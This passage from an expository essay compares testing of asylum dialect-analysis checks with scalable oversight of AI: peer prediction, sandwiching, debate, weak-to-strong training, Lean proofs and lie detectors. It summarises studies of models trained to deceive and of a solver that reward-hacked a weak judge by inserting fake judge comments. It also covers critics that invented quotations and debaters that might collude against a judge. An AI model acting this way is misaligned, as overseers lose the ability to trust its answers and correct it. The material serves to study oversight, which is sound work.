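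The Bundesregierung let members of parliament read the classified sample numbers, but the members cannot run tests with them or discuss them openly. Confidential access for outside testers would meet both concerns better. The testers would only need to submit recordings and receive the reports, not see how the software works inside. The university in Nuremberg that evaluated DIAS in 2024 must have had some access, but two years later its results were still unpublished. An agreement with outside testers should therefore fix in advance which figures they will publish and when. An impostor could learn a great deal about what to practise from a list of the tricks that worked, but very little from an overall detection rate, so the testers could publish the rate and keep the list confidential until BAMF had dealt with the tricks.

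### Paying people to pass

The most direct way to find out whether impostors can beat a check is to hire some. In an *adversarial test*, the testers know where everyone comes from and pay people to pass as something else. For DIAS it could work like this:

1. Recruit native speakers of other dialects, for example from Jordan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria, and verify where they grew up. Audition more people than necessary and keep the best mimics, because people who are good at accents are more likely to try this in real life.
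2. Recruit Syrians as well, including some who left as children, to measure the false-flag rate.
3. Pay everyone a fee, plus a much larger bonus for passing. In the game above, people would go twice as far if passing were worth twice as much, though no bonus will be worth as much as asylum.
4. Give the impostors several weeks to prepare, and assign each of them a strategy, such as learning a word list or working with a Syrian coach.
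5. Record everyone over BAMF's telephone line with the usual picture, and have ordinary staff decide whether each report supports the claim. The staff should not know which cases are tests, because people, like some AI models, may behave differently when they recognise one.
6. Report the detection rate for each strategy and home dialect, alongside the false-flag rate for the Syrians.
7. Teach the most successful strategy to new recruits and test it again. This shows whether its success was luck, and whether other people can copy it.

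The breakdown by strategy is essential, as these invented results show:

| Strategy | Attempts | Passed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| Word list | 60 | 12 | 80% |
| Syrian coach | 60 | 24 | 60% |
| Coach and a memorised description of the picture | 60 | 36 | 40% |

The overall detection rate is 67.5%, but that figure depends on how many people the testers assigned to each strategy. Once real impostors learn which strategy works best, they will tend to copy it, so 40% is a better guide to the detection rate an office should expect.

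Suppose instead that all 60 people who tried a strategy failed. It would be wrong to conclude that the strategy never works. If it really succeeded 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no success in 60 independent attempts would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%

That is unlikely but possible, so the test cannot rule out a success rate of nearly 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with no successes. To lower that limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures. These should come from different people, since ten attempts by one poor mimic reveal little about anyone else.

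The 5% limit also applies only to the strategy the 60 people used. If they all tried to disguise their accents, the result would not cover a Jordanian who keeps his own accent and claims to come from Daraa, just across the Syrian border.

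## Rewarding truthful reports that cannot be checked

Hiring people to pose as Syrians can show how often a check catches impostors, but not how many actual applicants are impostors. Asking the applicants directly would not work, because anyone who admitted to lying might be deported. Statisticians have found a way to ask that makes it safer to answer truthfully, and economists have found ways to reward honest answers that nobody will verify.

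### Asking a question without learning anyone's answer

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed letting chance decide which statement a person responds to. Suppose a researcher gives each applicant a bag of ten cards, seven reading "My claim is false" and three reading "My claim is true". The applicant draws a card without showing it to anyone, answers "yes" or "no" to the statement on it, and puts it back. The researcher hears the answer but doesn't know which statement it was about. Warner used a spinner, but Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* mentions dice, playing cards and coins as alternatives.

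If everyone follows the instructions, liars say "yes" 70% of the time and honest applicants 30% of the time. With *p* as the share of false claims:

share saying "yes" = 0.7 × *p* + 0.3 × (1 − *p*) = 0.30 + 0.40 × *p*

If 38% of applicants say "yes", then *p* = (0.38 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40 = 20%. This is Rogan and Gladen's correction with a detection rate of 70% and a false-flag rate of 30%, except that the researcher knows both rates exactly because he or she chose the cards.

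With 1,000 applicants, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. Matching the direct question's precision would take about nine times as many people.

Warner calculated when this loss is worth accepting. In one of his examples, 40% of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and a tenth of that minority deny it when asked directly. If the spinner selects the same group 90% of the time, the average squared error is about a fifth of that from direct questions. If it does so only 60% of the time, which protects people much better, the error is more than three times that from direct questions.

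A survey like this could help validate a classifier. Researchers could survey flagged and unflagged applicants separately, estimate how many in each group had lied, and work out the detection and false-flag rates. But the survey would have to be very large. Among the thousand applicants in the first table of known answers, 20 of the 830 who were not flagged had lied. A survey's estimate of that number would have a margin of error of about 65 people, so the estimated detection rate could be anywhere from about half to 100%.

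### When applicants would trust the cards

As Warner wrote, whether people cooperate is mainly an empirical question. An applicant facing an asylum office has good reasons not to cooperate. With these cards, a "yes" raises the probability that he is lying from 20% to 37%. That is far from proof, but an official who knew his answer could reasonably question him more closely, so the applicant is safer always saying "no".

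Suppose half of the liars always say "no" and everyone else follows the instructions. The share of "yes" answers falls to 31%, and the estimated share of false claims falls from 20% to 2.5%. The researcher could not detect this error from the data. If a quarter of the honest applicants also always said "no", the estimate would be −12.5%, which is impossible, so the researcher could at least tell that people were ignoring the cards.

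Applicants are more likely to trust the method if they can shuffle the cards themselves and if the person asking has no connection with the office. The random device must also be private. DRZE's *Randomized response*, from a German bioethics centre, describes a doping survey in which participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say "yes" whatever the truth. The researchers knew how common such birthdays were, but not when anyone's mother was born. An asylum office might have that date on file, so a mother's birthday might not be private enough to use there.

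Even with perfect privacy, applicants may still lie because they worry that a high overall figure will lead to stricter rules for all of them. The best time to ask is therefore once people's right to stay no longer depends on their original claim, as was the case for some people covered by the Dutch amnesty of 2007.

### Paying people to predict one another

*Peer prediction* rewards honesty by comparing each person's report with someone else's, whereas randomised response only makes honesty safer. Economists designed peer prediction for people such as product reviewers, who may be lazy or reluctant to criticise what they judge.

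Paying reviewers simply for agreeing with each other would not ensure honest reviews. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example in which half of all products are good. A good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the dissatisfied buyer were paid for agreeing with the next one, she would therefore pretend to be satisfied.

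Miller and colleagues instead turn her report into a prediction. The system predicts a 71% chance that the next buyer will report being satisfied if she reports that she is satisfied, and a 54% chance if she reports that she is dissatisfied. It then pays her according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the next buyer's actual report. On average, this rule pays the most for the most accurate prediction.

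| Dissatisfied buyer's report | Predicted chance that the next buyer is satisfied | Her average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied (true) | 54% | −0.69 |
| Satisfied (false) | 71% | −0.75 |

Adding a constant to every score makes the payments positive. She now does better by telling the truth, provided the next buyer does too. Economists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

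The method fails if a person's observation doesn't help predict the report used to score them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), about using language models for research in economic theory, describes a plan for eliciting honest grades that had this flaw. The statistic used to score graders was independent of what they had observed, so giving everyone the same grade would have scored at least as well as grading honestly.

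Miller and colleagues' system also requires knowing how often good and bad products satisfy buyers. Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) avoids this requirement by asking each person for both an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. It rewards accurate predictions and answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose a survey asks language analysts whether they have ever signed a report they doubted. If 30% say "yes" but the average prediction was 20%, a "yes" earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.41 and a "no" earns ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) ≈ −0.13.

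This favours honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. An analyst who has signed a doubtful report will think doing so is more common than her colleagues do, so she will expect more "yes" answers than the average prediction.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people, mainly by asking them what they recognised. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe the experimental evidence on peer prediction in general as mixed. People told the truth in some studies but colluded on uninformative answers in another. Prelec's guarantee also requires an unlimited number of respondents, but an asylum office is more likely to have two or three analysts per recording.

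### Agreement beyond what chance would produce

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a method that needs only a few judges, as long as each of them judges several cases. Suppose two analysts both listen to recording 7. One also listens to recording 3, and the other to recording 12. Each earns 1 point if they give the same answer about recording 7, but loses 1 point if the first analyst's answer about recording 3 matches the second's about recording 12. Agreement about two unrelated recordings can only come from the analysts' general habits, so subtracting it removes the reward for always giving the same answer.

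If half of all claims are true and each analyst is right 80% of the time, they agree on the shared recording when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), which makes 68%. They agree across different recordings 50% of the time. Each therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. (A general formula in the paper gives half this amount because it omits a factor of two, but the argument still holds.)

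| What both analysts do | Agreement on the same recording | Agreement across different recordings | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Say "yes" if the case number is even | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Analysts also earn more for careful work. If one analyst is 80% accurate, the other earns 0.06 points at 60% accuracy and 0.18 points at 80%. But the rewards shrink when one answer is rare. If only 10% of claims are false, two analysts who are 80% accurate earn about 0.06 points each, so the office would have to pay almost three times as much per point to provide the same incentive.

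Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works hard and tells the truth. Analysts who all reported the opposite of what they believed would earn just as much, but even a small chance that one of them is a trusted judge makes that strategy unattractive.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of the method. Analysts who answer by case number do no work and earn almost three times as much as honest ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof does not cover this, because they assume that the truth about the case is the only common basis for judges' answers. They also assume that judges don't know who else is working on a case, which makes such a scheme harder to arrange.

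Secrecy would not be enough if the shortcut were obvious. Students who grade each other's essays can judge them by length or grammatical errors instead of reading them carefully. Similarly, two analysts who hear an Egyptian *miš* in the first minute might both stop listening and answer "not Syrian", without having spoken to each other. The payments would reward them for taking this shortcut, just as shared errors make judges look more accurate than they are.

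Gao and colleagues proved that better scoring cannot solve this problem in general. Their result covers methods that use only the judges' reports and require no prior knowledge of how the observations are distributed. When careful work takes effort, every such method has situations where all the judges would be better off reporting something easy and irrelevant, because the method cannot distinguish agreement about the truth from agreement about something else.

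Their solution is to check some answers against a trusted evaluator's and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Suppose careful listening costs an analyst effort worth €6. A careful analyst matches the trusted answer 80% of the time, and one who uses case numbers matches it 50% of the time. If a match earns €200, careful listening raises an analyst's expected pay by €60 for each recording the office checks. Checking more than one recording in ten is therefore enough to make careful listening worthwhile, whatever the other analysts do.

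Using Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments for the unchecked recordings would weaken the incentive to be honest. At €200 per point, analysts who used case numbers would earn €100 for each unchecked recording, while honest analysts would earn €36. The office would have to check about 56% of recordings before honesty paid better for the group. This share shrinks as the peer payments fall and is smallest when they are zero. Gao and colleagues proved the same for every peer-prediction method they knew of that fell within their definition, under fairly general conditions.

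Dasgupta and Ghosh had rejected random checks as too wasteful for large-scale work. That may be true where each check is expensive and bonuses must be small. Gao and colleagues mainly had in mind university courses, where teaching assistants can check some grades and the rewards are marks instead of money. They report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class.

An asylum office cannot easily check an ordinary case, but it could spot-check its analysts by planting recordings of speakers whose origin is known. If analysts cannot tell which recordings are planted, they have a reason to be careful with every one.

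### People whose future depends on the answer

Peer prediction works much better for judges with no stake in the answer than for the people they judge. In the product example, the dissatisfied buyer earns about 0.06 points more by being honest than by lying. At €100 a point, that is €6, which may be enough if she has no other reason to lie, but not if the seller has promised her €20 for a good review. The system could outbid the seller by paying €400 a point. To get an asylum applicant to admit that his claim is false, it would have to offer him more than asylum is worth to him.

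Applicants also lack suitable peers. Two analysts can listen to the same recording independently, but few people besides an applicant and his family know where he grew up. His brother would be an excellent source if the two brothers had no chance to talk and nothing to gain, but they may have travelled together and may both need the same story to be believed.

Analysts can be biased too. They may dislike the applicant's ethnic group or want to please the office that pays them. But they usually have less at stake than the applicant, and the office can replace an analyst or assign the recording to someone else.

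### Peer prediction for language models

With a language model, a developer has more control over the incentives, because they can base the training reward for its answers entirely on peer prediction. However, the developer cannot rule out that earlier training left the model with habits that conflict with honesty.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a small model, called the expert, to score the answers of larger ones. The expert estimates how likely model B's answer is before and after seeing model A's answer. Model A's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. If the probability rises from 10% to 20%, for example, A scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often predict other people's mistakes, while a misleading answer is less useful for predicting what others will say.

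They tested this on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, using the correct answers only to measure the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

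The scores are much less reliable for single questions. Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, using many combinations of models and experts. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the combination. They found that peer prediction resisted deception better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored, perhaps because a weak expert depends more on the answers it sees. But the 81% came from an expert larger than the models it scored. In a separate test of how well scores predicted correct answers, an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters did better than peer prediction with any expert.

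The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A high score for an answer about Syrian geography would therefore be weak evidence that the answer was right.

Deceptive models could also outscore honest ones if there were enough of them. With four models and an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when there were equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and results were mixed with three deceivers. The theoretical guarantees do not cover collusion.

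*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses several models to judge whether another model's answers are correct. For each pair of judges, it counts the answers that both mark correct, both mark incorrect, only the first marks correct, and only the second marks correct. The reward depends on the product of the two agreement counts minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If two judges that are each 80% accurate assess 100 answers, half of them correct, this is typically 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900. A judge that always gives the same verdict gets zero. The system calculates this figure for two batches of answers and multiplies the results.

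Chen and colleagues report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods on several question sets, without retraining the models. Their proof that honesty always earns the highest reward assumes that each judge has no information beyond its own opinion. Two judges that used an irrelevant signal, such as whether an answer's number was even, would get 50 × 50 − 0 × 0 = 2,500 in each batch. The models' shared mistakes could have a similar effect without collusion.

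In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They had a model answer the same true-or-false question many times while a user pressed for a particular answer. In each response, the model also predicted how many of the other responses would say "true", and training rewarded responses with high truth-serum scores. The share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method performed about as well as two methods that train on correct answers and better than a third, but it required much more computing.

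It is less clear that the theory explains this success. Two versions of another peer-prediction method, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, also make honesty an equilibrium but did not reduce sycophancy, while a simpler method that asks for no predictions did. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the reduction comes from rewarding rarer answers more. They also point out that the score concerns the model's beliefs, which may be wrong. If training has given the model the false belief that people in Aleppo say *miš* for "not", most of its responses will repeat the mistake, even if they are honest.

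## Testing the oversight of AI answers that evaluators cannot verify

Like an asylum interviewer, a developer who asks a language model whether a 50,000-line program has a security hole must decide whether to rely on an answer she can't check in the time she has. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that it is hard to verify whether these methods work, because the tasks that need them are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate.

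The incentives are similar too. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that an evaluator approves. If the evaluator overlooks a certain kind of mistake, an answer containing it receives as much reward as a correct one, and a confident tone may increase that reward. Training can therefore produce answers that look right but are wrong, even if nobody wanted the model to deceive.

Developers can copy, rerun and retrain an AI model, which an asylum office can't do with an applicant. A tester can ask a model the same question a thousand times in different words without earlier attempts affecting its answers, whereas an applicant remembers the first interview. A tester can also train one copy of the model to lie and compare it with the original. Known-answer tests are therefore much cheaper for AI, and they can use the same system that people will rely on, instead of volunteers who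 may differ from real applicants. But retraining changes the system, so an error rate measured beforehand may not apply to the retrained version.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, which tests oversight on tasks where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. One of her examples is medical advice from a language model trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and bad advice from social media. People without medical training try to get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or looking anything up. When they are satisfied, doctors score the result.

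Sandwiching is a known-answer test of the whole combination of people, model and method. The experts can recognise the right answers but withhold them until the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that researchers can use the scores to improve the method and try again. The aim is a method that eventually works on the first attempt, because no experts will be able to correct it on tasks that nobody can check.

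Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts. Participants could question a chatbot while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group had exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other had questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The second group had five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
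|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but these averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had beaten the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do in real use. The feedback probably taught participants little, as their accuracy with the model rose by less than one percentage point between the first and second halves.

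Some participants asked the model about each possible answer in a separate conversation, so that it could not simply defend its earlier responses. Interviewers cannot do this with applicants, who remember their earlier answers.

The participants' overconfidence is more worrying, because a supervisor without an answer key has little besides confidence to go on. On the exam questions, access to the model raised their confidence from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy with the model was 75%. When the group's combined vote had a confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

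### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

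| Help for the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Guessing between two possible answers would score 50%. When Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with a single adviser. This is encouraging for debate, because training tends to make models more persuasive. But the judges in this experiment lacked information more than ability. A genuine quotation can settle a question about a story for anyone who can read, but quoting a line of a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow the proof.

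*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judges. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only from the proposer. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

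Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic can name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check this by working through the program with that input. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges more often just summarised the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

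Debate made human judges somewhat more accurate in an experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51% to 49%. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges, which would mean a margin of error of about ten points. In a larger group that included people who later discussed the question together, 61% were right after the debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

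AI judges did not benefit reliably. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding judges may not help much either, since the best ones share most of their mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 points.

### When style wins the argument

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions with no answer key, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But a sincere debater can be wrong, and this advantage would then help the wrong side.

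Presentation can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on early information. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person.

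Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so jargon chosen at random probably has less effect. But training selects arguments in a similar way, because it reinforces those that win. Only one side in each debate was manipulative. If training taught both sides the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out, but the judge would have only bad arguments to read.

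### Training against a weak judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it according to a weaker model's verdicts on its solutions. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written checks shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key would have seen the reward rising and might have thought training was going well.

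Adding a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations and made false accusations, and the judge often believed them. Allowing the solver to reply made that judge more reliable. Even without an answer key, evaluators can easily notice a critic that always wins, but one that wins 60% of the time by bluffing would be harder to detect. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained to debate will exploit the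 judge unless developers restrict them.

### Weak supervisors and stronger models

Another approach is to train a strong model on a weaker one's labels and see whether it becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues studied this *weak-to-strong* training in 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts. The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

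The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90%, and the strong model reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 50%, of the gap.

A student can beat its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random, for the same reason that a classifier can learn the right rule from labels with random errors. But if the teacher approves every long answer, a capable student can learn to write long answers. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover 0% of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels.

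The percentage of the gap recovered can make a small improvement sound large. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers, which reached 77.3% accuracy. That gap was less than five percentage points, so debate improved accuracy by about two points. Publishing all three accuracies is more informative.

Calculating each of those accuracies requires correct answers. A developer who can calculate the ceiling already has the labels needed to train the model properly, so the measure is useful only for predicting what will happen on other tasks.

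### When the gap in ability grows

Future supervisors may be much further behind the systems they oversee than the judges in these experiments. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of this gap in four games between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d* ÷ 400))

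Here *d* is the system's rating in the game minus the overseer's. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

One proposed solution is a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage over a system of equal general ability. If the final system is 400 points more capable than the trusted model, overseeing it in a single step leaves a 200-point advantage and a 76% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 91% at each step and 83% for both. With ten steps of 40 points, it is 96% at each step but only 68% for all ten.

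If the game favours neither side, adding steps lowers the chance of success, from 9% with one step to 6% with two. These calculations also multiply the chances as if failures at different steps were unrelated, but models in a chain may well share blind spots.

Engels and colleagues estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability, such a chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. The rates were between 9% and 14% in the other games, which involved finding a hidden killer among villagers, detecting sabotaged code and preventing a simulated escape. All the rates fell for stronger systems. Debate did best partly because more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. This pattern appeared on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, greater ability made little difference to either role. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the two debaters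 would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

Even an honest opponent may be unable to find the flaw in a false argument. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a million ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these million claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither side can do. The opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime and still be unable to say which claim is wrong.

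*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this an obfuscated argument and proposes a different kind of debate. The opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability for each claim instead of picking out the false one. In the example, the estimator could say that each claim is 99.9999% likely to be true, which implies that about one in the million is false. If neither side can tell which one, the other debater can't improve on those estimates. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, and language models may not be able to estimate such probabilities nearly as well.

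### From known answers to unknown ones

People usually justify using these methods by inferring that a method that worked where we knew the answer also works where we do not. That inference needs several premises, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

One premise is that the method worked on the test. This is fairly safe for mathematics problems, since answer keys are mostly right. However, a correct final answer may come from faulty reasoning, which the developer would then reward. Experts can reduce this worry by reading a sample of the solutions, because the test uses problems they understand.

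It is harder to show that the unchecked tasks are similar enough to the tested ones. Tasks tend to have answer keys because something can settle the answer, such as a calculation, a quotation or a program that crashes, and a judge can check the same evidence during a debate. No calculation can settle whether a long report gives a fair picture of a company's finances, and Kenton and colleagues accept that judges may find persuasive nonsense much harder to detect on such questions.

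The best defence is to test the method on tasks that gradually become more like the ones evaluators cannot verify. Developers could begin with easy exam questions, move on to problems that only a few specialists can solve, and then use questions whose answers arrive later, such as the result of a chemistry experiment that is still running. If accuracy held up throughout, they could reasonably expect it to hold on tasks that are slightly harder to verify. The strength of this evidence depends on how many kinds of task were tested, not how many questions. If a method never failed on 20 kinds of task, its failure rate could still be as high as about 15% (3 divided by 20). Even that limit applies only to tasks chosen at random from the same pool, and the tasks evaluators cannot verify are not chosen that way.

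The inference also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers. A model that has learned to solve problems correctly may keep doing so, and developers can hide questions with known answers among the others. But if developers also train the model on tasks they cannot check, they reward it for winning approval instead of for being correct. The model could then learn one habit for exam questions and another for essays, and exam questions are easy to recognise. Tests for lying address part of this problem, but a model can also pick up bad habits without lying.

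Finally, the supervisor has to be as good at judging the new answers as the old ones. Supervisors may have better AI assistants by then, and more capable judges did better in most of Engels and colleagues' debates, but those results come from existing models on questions people could answer. The participants who were 99% confident but 81% correct suggest that a supervisor may not notice having fallen too far behind.

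These doubts matter less when a method fails a known-answer test. If a judge accepts false solutions to problems with known answers, developers have little reason to trust it with harder ones. They can therefore use these tests to reject a method with much more confidence than to approve one.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Some answers come with a certificate, meaning evidence that makes them easy to check. Factoring a 600-digit number may be impossible in practice, but if someone supplies the two factors, a computer can check them instantly by multiplying them. The check works regardless of how the factors were found or whether the person who found them is honest.

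Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI used it for a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with many on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any arrangement of the switches satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ arrangements. The hypothesis said that the time needed must grow exponentially, so that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method would need time of at least 2^(*cn*). OpenAI's model found a method that takes less time than this once *n* is large enough, however small *c* is.

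In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the field, accepted the result without having verified the proof. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Lean had already checked that the proof was valid, but mathematicians planned to write a version that people could follow and to hold review meetings, which will help them understand why the method works.

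Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. A proof about puzzles with at most ten switches could pass every check and have no bearing on the hypothesis. A mistaken definition could cause the same problem and be harder to notice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a running-time bound slightly weaker than the written paper's but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the statement is far less work than following the whole proof, but it requires a person who understands the question.

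People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a true theorem. Szeider calculated that the new method tries every arrangement unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The theorem therefore doesn't help an engineer who hears that 3-SAT is easier than expected and hopes to solve scheduling problems faster.

A certificate of this kind protects against a deceptive model because a confident tone has no effect on Lean. A misleading proof could pass only through a bug in the checker or an extra assumption, and people can look for both. But Lean can only check what follows from the assumptions it is given. It could verify that a man who lived in Damascus until he was twelve meets an asylum office's definition of growing up in Syria, but someone would still have to find out where he lived.

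## Validating detectors of dishonest AI models

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof without anyone having to trust the model that wrote it, but most model answers come without a proof. Researchers have therefore built detectors to tell whether a model believes what it says. Testing these classifiers requires examples that somebody has correctly labelled as lies.

Labels for dishonesty are harder to get than labels for mistakes. If a model says that Aleppo is the capital of Syria, a tester can check an atlas and see that it is wrong. To call the answer a lie, the tester also needs to know that the model believed the capital was Damascus. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more on *strategic deception*,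 where a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve some outcome. A tester then has to know what the model was trying to do as well as what it believed. Nobody can observe either directly, so testers infer them from what the model says and does in other situations.

### Error, role-play or lie

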